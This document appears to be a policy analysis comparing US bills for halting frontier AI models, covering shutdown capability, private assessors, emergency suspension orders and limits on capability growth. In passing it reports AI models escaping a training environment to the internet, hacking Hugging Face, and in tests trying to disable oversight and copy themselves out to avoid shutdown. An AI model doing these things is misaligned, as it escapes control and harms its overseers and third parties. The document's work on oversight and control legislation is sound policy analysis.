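Lieu and Moran argue that the government needs clear authority to stop a model and that companies need the means to obey. The second point distinguishes their bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, pointed out that no law guarantees that developers "can actually shut a system down" when it malfunctions or escapes control. If a company lacked that ability, its model would keep running even after a valid shutdown order.

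An incident at OpenAI two months later supports this argument. On 20 September, an internal research model reached the public internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. TechSpot reported that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

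The bill would only partly solve this problem. Companies would have to "maintain a technical capability" to shut models down, but the text does not require them to practise using it. The government would check compliance with an order after the company had confirmed that it complied, and by then a faulty switch would already have caused a delay. The Secretary could require regular drills in the rule, but it would be safer for Congress to put them in the statute.

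Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, made a commercial case for the bill, arguing that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers their competitors cannot. If that incentive were enough, companies would build reliable switches without a law. A law is better justified by the fact that customers can't easily check a switch before an emergency, and a runaway model may harm people who aren't customers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute added that in controlled tests advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. A switch therefore has to work even when the model interferes with it.

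### Stopping a model on the company's own computers

A hosted model is the easiest kind to stop. An AI agent needs a new output from the model for each step of its work, so it stops when the company stops inference. But any ordinary program the agent has already started on someone else's machine will keep running, and after a cyberattack the victims would still have to find and remove it.

The export controls on Anthropic are the best evidence about a compelled halt. The Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, Roll Call reported, so it suspended access for everyone. Later in June the department lifted the controls and the company put the models back online. A company can evidently withdraw a hosted model under legal pressure, but a limited order can become a full shutdown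 if the company cannot tell the targeted users from others. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that would not help if officials defined the accounts by information the company did not have.

It is less clear whether the Secretary could order a halt to internal use. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties, which would exclude OpenAI's prototype, but the text allows a broader reading. The bill defines a covered model only by its training cost and puts the third-party condition in its definition of a company. If a company qualified because of a model it sold, all its models that were expensive to train might be covered, including those used only by its own staff. The sponsors should settle this in the text, since both of the OpenAI incidents described here involved unreleased models.

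OpenAI has shown that a company can stop internal work on a large scale. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's account of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes "great cost and delays" to frontier research but gives no figure. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that date. OpenAI also deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. This is close to what the bill would require, because a company under a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights.

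OpenAI's pause after the September incident went further. The company stopped the affected run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work would resume once OpenAI had confirmed that the gap in its network controls was closed and had done more adversarial testing. It decided not to continue training the model that had reached the internet and planned a new run instead. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company announced in October that training and internal use had resumed, with no internet access for frontier training.

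By November OpenAI had also built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release, including a stop that takes at most 35 seconds. Each time a research job requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. If someone has cancelled the permission, the job gets no output. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the computers briefly store recent permissions, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The article adds that the system covers all frontier research jobs, while OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model down. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the design also stops model output if the control system itself fails, which is the right default after what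 happened in September.

The technical stop is probably no longer the slow part, at least at OpenAI. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop a job, and that decision usually takes much longer. If the new system had been in place on 20 September and an employee had used it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended in under 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. OpenAI's August rules gave staff up to 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false before they had to pause the activity. A federal order would take even longer, since officials would first have to learn of the incident, consult two other agencies and choose a proportionate measure.

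These pauses are weaker evidence about what would happen if the government ordered a company to halt against its wishes. OpenAI chose what to stop, when to stop and what repair would be sufficient. It could keep smaller training runs going and move its safety research to the secure environments first. Its engineers knew which jobs were running and wanted to stop them. A company forced to halt might dispute the danger and interpret the order as narrowly as its lawyers thought they could defend. Officials would need their own list of the company's models and computing clusters to notice anything missing, and the bill does not require companies to provide one in advance.

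According to OpenAI, both pauses were also short, and neither took a public product offline. A company might accept two weeks of delayed research to repair its reputation after a break-in, but it would have much stronger reasons to resist an open-ended order that cut off its main source of income.

### Copies on other people's machines

Many companies also supply their models through cloud partners or install them on a large customer's own hardware. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes separate security duties for developers, for "inference providers" that host and run models, and for businesses that offer them to end users. The Kill Switch Act could directly cover a partner that operates a model somebody else developed, but only if the partner earns $500 million a year from that model.

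Suppose a developer supplies a model to 12 cloud hosts, and only two of them earn that much. The Secretary could send orders to the developer and those two hosts. To stop the other ten, the developer would need a contract that let it withdraw the model and a technical way to do so if a host was slow or unwilling. For hosts abroad, it might have to rely on the contract alone.

One technical solution is to require each remote copy to get a new key from the developer every 24 hours, so that a copy without one would stop within a day. This works only if the hardware keeps the weights encrypted, since a customer who could read them could run them without the key. It also makes customers more vulnerable to accidents. For example, a hospital that lost its internet connection for two days would lose its model too. The bill leaves the Secretary to decide by rule whether a developer's off switch has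 to work on remote copies.

Published weights are beyond the reach of any such system. During its investigation, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Neither Z.ai nor the US government could have switched that copy off. This helped the defenders in this case, because they kept stolen credentials on their own systems and did not depend on an outside supplier.

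The bill would probably not cover a developer that only publishes weights, because it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. A large company that sold access to a model and also published its weights could shut down its own service but not the downloaded copies. If the Secretary's rule required it to be able to stop both, it could comply only by keeping the weights private, so the rule would in effect ban open release for the companies it covered. Lieu does not seem to have had this in mind. In a CNBC interview, which his office published as *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already carrying out unauthorised hacks.

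Theft is harder to prepare for, but the Secretary could act before a model copied its own weights outside the company, because the bill counts a model gaining unauthorised access to its weights as a loss-of-control scenario. If a copy did get out, the thief or the model would still need many expensive chips to run it, and a cloud company might be able to find and stop it. But an order can go only to "the covered entity at issue", which would not normally include a data centre that had unknowingly rented out the chips.

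### The cost to people who depend on a model

A halt also harms people who had nothing to do with the incident. For example, if a payments company uses a hosted model to check transactions for fraud and the model is shut down, the company must either let payments through unchecked or hold them until it has another model ready. Switching can take weeks, because the company has to adapt its software and test the replacement. A security team that relies on the same model might lose it during the attack that prompted the order.

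Moving customers to an earlier version, one of the measures the Secretary would have to consider for the rule, could reduce these costs considerably. This works when the problem is new, such as a capability the earlier version lacked. If both versions have the same weakness, the company has to withdraw both. Throttling is another compromise, but it suits some dangers better than others. Slowing a model can limit the damage it does in a cyberattack, but it doesn't make a dangerous answer to a single question any safer.

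Foreign customers have a further reason to worry, since they have no vote in the United States and little influence over American officials' decisions. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch" on technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill might reassure some governments because it requires a finding and allows an appeal, whereas the June restrictions came abruptly. But it would also confirm that the US government could turn off a model their hospitals or banks relied on.

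These consequences would make any Secretary reluctant to order a full shutdown of a widely used model, and companies would know that. The milder measures are therefore likely to matter more. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown capability, but the only explicit limit on an order is that it must be proportionate to the incident. The bill provides no compensation for users and does not require hospitals, utilities or banks to keep a backup. Companies under an order would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable", and in an emergency the notice might arrive after the model had stopped.

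## Suspension by the Commerce Secretary: the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt to a model before it had harmed anyone. Each order would expire unless the Secretary renewed it. Outside an emergency, companies could train and release models without asking permission or waiting for a test result. They would have to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and the biggest would have to hire a licensed private assessor to judge whether they manage it well enough.

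The sponsors wanted rules that fall mainly on a few companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Unlike a licence, this approach does not make useful models wait for approval. But a developer can publish the required report on the day of release, so officials may learn about a new model only when the public does.

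### Three tiers of developer

The House text sorts developers into tiers by compute, revenue and spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release; report of any critical safety incident within 72 hours |
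| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework, which it must follow; yearly outside audit; registration; summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

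A critical safety incident can be a theft of weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control over a model. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if that materially raises catastrophic risk. The bill exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, but has no such exemption for loss of control. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion within three days of learning about it, even though the intrusion began in a test. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days and probably exempts that incident.

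A company has to pass both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up a tier. One that had spent $20 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where it would not have to register and would have to publish a report only when it released a model. If it kept its models in-house, it would only have to send the government incident reports. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a LessWrong post on an earlier draft, cited Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as a well-funded developer that a revenue test could exempt. The bottom tier in the July bill has no revenue test, which narrows that gap without closing it.

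A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation but not lower them. This limit is odd because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer learned to match a 10^26-operation model with half the compute, the new model would fall outside the bill, and only another act of Congress could extend the rules to it.

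The duty to follow a published framework gives the government a modest way to hold back a model without an emergency. If a company released a model that exceeded the level of risk its framework allowed, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction and fines of up to $1 million a day. Each company writes its own framework, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary sets, so the government would have more to enforce against a cautious company than against a reckless one.

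The registration requirement adds little pressure. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement listing its owners, offices and contacts. The fine for violating this is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a small sum for a company with $1 billion in AI spending.

### How private assessors would get and keep a licence

The bill gives the routine work of judging risk to independent verification organizations. In June Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defended this choice on the ground that private bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan covering:

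- the benchmarks and methods it would use;
- the qualifications of its staff and the subcontractors it would hire;
- its procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that developers carry it out;
- its way of keeping up with changes in the technology.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

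A developer that has hired an IVO must give the IVO access to its records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, covering internal use as well as release. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. That opinion must reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. If the IVO concludes that new evidence undermines an earlier finding that a developer was managing its risks acceptably, it must report this within seven days.

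The bill does not clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The developer would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or not replying, but an honest reply that it intended to do nothing would apparently satisfy the text. The IVO would record its disapproval, and the model would stay on sale. The developer would still have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment, so customers and insurers might press it to act on the recommendations.

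The standard that IVOs apply is also permissive. They must judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that causes $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $100 million a year. If its benefits were worth $5 billion a year, it would pass easily, even if most of those benefits went to its maker and customers while strangers bore the risk. Putting a value on a very small chance of a very large disaster is also the least reliable part of the calculation.

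IVOs have reasons to be strict and reasons to be lenient. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a reason to record any problem it suspects. But developers choose their IVOs, and if only five companies were in the top tier, an IVO that offended one of them could lose a fifth of its possible clients. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result in the yearly audits of large developers, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the regulations. Congress would do better to write the same payment rule for IVOs into the statute.

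People harmed by a model could sue the IVO that had assessed it only if they had clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious physical injury. This protection may be necessary to attract assessors, since one mistake could otherwise lead to a billion-dollar claim, but it makes the threat of losing their licence almost the only check on them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent and had enough capacity.

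The scheme would also start slowly. If the President signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the Under Secretary granted that licence on 1 October 2027, assessments might not begin until October 2028. The executive branch is already moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

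### What the Secretary could suspend

Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would be available from the day the bill became law. The finding must be in writing and give its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such a risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

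This trigger is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a distant disaster. If researchers found that a hosted model would give novices unpublished help with a pathogen, the Secretary could act at once, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires an incident first. A developer that disclosed a material risk on this scale in its own safety report might meet the definition continuously. A court could read "imminent" more narrowly, but judges normally follow a statute's own definition.

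An order can stop a whole model, or it can apply only to particular customers, uses or channels of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. The Secretary could, for example, restrict a model's help with virology to vetted laboratories without restricting the rest of the service. The order would also cover versions the developer made by fine-tuning or compressing the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade it by distilling the same abilities into a model with another name.

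An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. That probably includes a cloud company that hosts the model under contract, even one too small for the Kill Switch Act to cover. It would not include a stranger who had downloaded published weights.

The Secretary should be able to stop a training run under the power over development, but the definitions make it somewhat unclear when. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and on day 60 of the 116-day run described earlier, the developer would have used only about 5.2 × 10^25. The better reading is that a company can be developing a frontier model before it has finished one, especially as a company becomes a frontier developer under the bill once it has "initiated the training". A clause covering planned compute would remove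 the doubt.

Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill does not require companies to build and maintain a shutdown mechanism. An order must set a timeline for compliance, but a company whose switch failed, as OpenAI's did in September, would discover the problem only when it tried to comply. A law that combined the Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a switch with this bill's earlier trigger would be stronger than either bill.

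### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the Secretary decides there is no time for this, the order can take effect immediately, with a written explanation. The table shows the dates for an order served on 1 March, with every step taken as late as the bill allows.

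| Step | Limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary sends the order to congressional committees | 3 days | 4 March |
| Developer asks for a hearing | 10 days | 11 March |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after receiving the request | 10 April |
| Provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it | 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner | 15 April |
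| Final order lapses unless renewed | 90 days | 14 July |
| First renewal lapses unless renewed again | 90 days | 12 October |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and bears the burden of demonstrating that "adequate evidence" supports it, a term the bill does not define. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the official who issued the order also decides whether to uphold it.

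The deadlines protect the developer better than the hearing does. If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses. A final order can only follow a provisional order that is still in force, and the Secretary may not issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. A Secretary who misses the deadline therefore loses the power to stop the model on the original evidence. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, if officials do not respond, that counts as a refusal and the order continues.

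The Secretary can renew an order for 90 days any number of times, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift an order, wholly or partly, once the developer has met the conditions stated in it or the risk is no longer imminent. A developer can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. It does not have to prove that its model is safe in general.

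No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear claims that the statute itself is unconstitutional. A company could lose 45 days of revenue because of an order based on weak evidence, and if the order then lapsed, the company might never get a ruling on whether it was justified. That is a lot to impose on a company to avoid delay, and a judge could surely hear an urgent application while the order stayed in force. After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

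Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. That is half the Kill Switch Act's maximum, but more than twice the roughly $4.6 million a day that a company at the bottom of the top tier takes in. Wilful violations could also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison. State attorneys general could sue over missing reports and assessments. Trahan's office praised that arrangement in June because it meant the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", but enforcing a suspension order would depend on the federal government alone, since only the US Attorney General could bring a civil case.

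### The only route

One clause would keep the rest of the executive branch from bypassing this procedure. It makes section 8 "the exclusive means by which any department, agency, officer, or employee" of the federal government, "including the President", may take an action with "the purpose or effect of suspending, restricting, conditioning, or otherwise limiting" a developer's work on a frontier model. The clause applies only to actions taken wholly or in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any such action outside section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. Officials could still use powers such as export controls on other grounds, but how freely would depend on how courts read the broad definition of imminent risk.

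Of S. 5616, the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, only the FRONTIER Act expressly lets an official suspend a frontier model's development and internal use as well as its deployment. Some early commentary gave it too much credit by calling it the first introduced federal bill that would let somebody turn off a frontier model. S. 5616, which Romney and his colleagues introduced 19 months earlier, would have let an official prohibit a model's deployment, but not withdraw a model already lawfully in use. The Kill Switch Act allows a running model to be shut down, and its sponsors introduced it the same day as the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

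### Warning, investigation and money

The Secretary must learn of a danger before using the power, but the bill requires only one kind of warning. An IVO must refer a matter to the Secretary within 72 hours of determining that a developer's model falls short of the required risk mitigation in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Only very large developers must hire an IVO, so nobody has this duty for other developers. Their incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but need not pass them on. After a referral, the Secretary does not have to issue an order or explain a decision not to.

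This criticism is sound, and the gap may be slightly worse than it looks, because the duty to refer arises only if the model also fails the test that weighs benefits against risks. An IVO that saw an imminent danger but thought the benefits greater would not have to tell the Secretary directly. It would only have to describe the danger in its next report to the Under Secretary, which could be months away. The Secretary's own power has no such balancing test, so the duty to refer should not have one either. Congress could also require the Under Secretary to forward serious incident reports within a day.

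The bill provides some investigative powers, despite complaints that it has none, but they are weaker for smaller developers. After an incident at a very large developer, the Under Secretary can require an extra assessment at any time, and the IVO conducting it has a right of access to the company's systems and staff. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can then demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials. For smaller developers, they have no subpoena power, and they can request a large developer's audit report only in redacted form. If a bottom-tier company reported that it had lost control of a model but gave few details, the bill would provide no clear way to compel it to hand over its logs. The Under Secretary could issue a regulation requiring more information in incident reports, which would help if the required information included what investigators turned out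 to need.

Money is a more basic problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the post of Under Secretary rests on a single line in the bill's definitions. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, but the bill gives the post no budget, staff or fixed term. S. 5616 would have given its office money and staff. The FRONTIER Act charges large developers fees, but only enough to pay for the register.

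According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, this official would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable licence is issued, so if the office took an extra year to license one, they would go an extra year without assessment. The emergency power depends less on new money, since the Secretary could draw on staff elsewhere in the department, including CAISI's testers.

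ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let anyone, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident, but this would not cover other breaches, such as misleading an assessor. Nor would the bill protect employees from dismissal. Although the bill relies heavily on early warning, the Under Secretary would have to read only developers' reports about themselves, not reports from their staff.

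### From the June draft to Trahan's revision

The bill came from the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft with separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. In July the sponsors dropped most of the other subjects and introduced a rewritten version of the frontier AI title.

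*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the draft's definitions with those in state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the draft's threshold for large developers, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its effect on the states.

| | June draft | July bill |
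|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | Revenue above $50 million | No minimum revenue |
| Developers that need an IVO | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Deception by a model counts as an incident | No | Yes, outside tests designed to elicit it |
| Catastrophic harm must come from a single incident | No | Yes |
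| Emergency orders | Apparently none | Commerce Secretary |
| State laws overridden | Those regulating model development, for three years | New duties on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, with no end date |

The emergency power appears to date from July. Under the GAAIA discussion draft, CAISI would have written voluntary guidelines and standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. In July, Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Commerce Department's improvised export controls on Anthropic showed the need for a statute. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

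Some of the July changes narrowed the law. The requirement that harm come from a single incident limits both the new emergency power and the reporting rules. If a model helped 30 unconnected criminals kill two people each, the 60 deaths would not count as one catastrophe. The changes also raised the threshold for IVO assessment, exempting companies that the draft would have covered. The new version still won over some doubters. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on independent auditing of AI companies, welcomed its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

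The Hugging Face intrusion strengthened the sponsors' case. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said in a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Her argument supports the reporting rules more directly than the emergency power. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that another co-sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to go further by adding language on keeping models contained, and that he was seeking a committee session in September to amend the bill. In September, LegiScan still listed no action on the bill after the day it was introduced.

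By early December, Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a sponsor, though Hashim and colleagues report that she was still talking to him. The revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, which may have made it harder for him to sponsor.

The revision also seems to widen the halt power. Under the July bill, officials could stop a model only through an emergency order. The revision combines a power to block dangerous models with a system of evaluations, which suggests that a bad evaluation could stop a release. Hashim and colleagues do not say how dangerous a model must be, how long a block would last, or whether the revision keeps the clause on exclusive means. Because the revision sets no binding federal safety standards, developers would find it hard to predict whether a model would be blocked, and the regulator would have to defend each block with evidence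 about that particular model.

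## Limits on the growth of capabilities: the SAFE AI Act and the Sanders bill

The FRONTIER Act would let an official stop work on a model only after finding that the model presents a catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act in the House and Bernie Sanders's bill in the Senate treat the growth of AI capabilities as a danger in itself. On this view, a company could make every model it sells reasonably safe and still advance so fast, or so far, that nobody could control what came next. Rules about release would do little to prevent that, because the advance happens in training runs and research that customers never see.

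The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The better systems then take over more of the research, so each generation may arrive sooner than the last.

Safety work takes time, and there would be less time for it if new generations of models arrived faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland,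 Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability.

People who want to slow development disagree about how much. Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate a wider slowdown with China. The SAFE AI Act would probably let officials choose a mild limit or something close to Lifland's pause. A ban on superintelligence would limit how far development may go, whatever its speed.

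### Evaluators inside the companies

Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, wrote the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and the draft text on 2 December. The December release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as the "boldest, most comprehensive legislation to date" on frontier AI safety.

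Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, would let the Energy Department collect companies' weights, and one objection is that the government would then have to guard a second copy. On-site evaluation avoids this problem because the weights can stay on the developer's computers. Evaluators on site could also check that they were testing the final version of a model, which outside testers often cannot do.

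A known weakness of this arrangement is that an evaluator who spends years in one company may come to see its risks as the staff do, or hope for a job there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and moves them to another site after at most seven years. AI evaluators would probably need a much shorter limit.

Testing before internal deployment is the bigger departure from the other bills. It would take place before a company's staff used a new model for AI research, the stage that matters most for recursive self-improvement. It is hard to define when internal deployment begins, because engineers save copies of the unfinished model during a long training run and try them out. Evaluators might have to clear a new copy every few days if every trial counted as deployment, but if none did, an unfinished copy could write training code for months as an "experiment".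 A workable rule might depend on how the output is used, so that studying a model's answers would be a trial but using its code in the next training run would be deployment.

Even a good definition would not cover every danger. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September did so from a training environment, before any test of this kind would have been due. An on-site evaluator might have noticed the escape or heard about it the same day, but only if the law gave evaluators access to training as well as to finished models.

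Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under S. 2938, by contrast, a cooperative developer could release a model that had tested badly. The Secretary's judgement would also be useful where the standards were out of date, for instance if a model met all of them but had an ability nobody had thought to test. The drawback is that a developer could meet every published standard and still not know whether it would be allowed to sell its product.

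Hashim and colleagues describe the power to block as applying to release. A company that used a substandard model internally would presumably face the civil penalties that Jacobs promises, and the Secretary might need an emergency order to stop that use.

The draft gives ARI and its coalition most of what they asked for in September. The coalition, which ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, insisted that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. Maloy describes the bill more modestly in the statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, arguing that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That is an argument for testing before release. Testing before internal use goes further, and other Republicans may find it harder to accept.

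### Emergency orders and liability

The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency halting orders. Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" against models that present a "serious and immediate danger". A danger can exist before any damage, so the Secretary could act before an incident, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow. "Serious" also sounds less demanding than the FRONTIER Act's catastrophic risk. A model that was breaking into hospital networks and had caused $40 million in damage would surely be a serious danger, even if nobody expected it to kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in harm.

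The sponsors promise "due process", but neither their announcement nor Hashim and colleagues give a time limit for an order or a procedure for reviewing one. Both would matter to a company whose main product is offline. Even without special provisions, the company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and ask a judge to suspend the order. The court would normally ask whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for the order. The company would bear the cost of the halt until the judge ruled. The word "targeted" suggests orders against particular models, a much narrower power than the industry-wide moratorium in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 act.

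A separate part of the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Existing law handles such cases badly. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI had intended the intrusion. To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, using evidence that OpenAI mostly held. If the new liability applied however careful the developer had been, Hugging Face would only need to prove that OpenAI's models broke in and what the intrusion cost.

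This would make it more expensive for companies to rush. A company deciding whether to give 10,000 agents access to the internet would have to count the damage they might do to strangers as its own cost. But liability deters a company only up to what the company is worth. If a firm worth $20 billion takes a risk that could cause $500 billion in damage, it can lose at most 4% of that amount. That is one reason to combine liability with a power to stop a model before it does damage.

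The word "unintended" also limits the rule. If a criminal told a model to attack a bank, the criminal, at least, would have intended the attack, and the bank might have to rely on older law. Open-weight models are a harder case because a stranger could download one, remove its safeguards and lose control of it. A court would then have to decide whether the original developer should pay.

### The clause on growth

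The most unusual provision would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, make companies set and keep "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or similar limits on the "inputs" they use to build frontier models. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues, who quote these passages, call the draft the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement.

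The clause permits CAISI to impose limits but apparently does not require it to. CAISI belongs to a department whose other main job is to promote American business, and an administration that wanted faster progress could choose not to use the power.

As quoted, the clause has companies "specify" the bounds, so a company might write its own limit and CAISI would then enforce it. This would use the company's knowledge of its own research, but it would work only if CAISI could reject a limit that was too high. Otherwise, a company that expected to double its training compute could promise not to quadruple it. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks have the same weakness.

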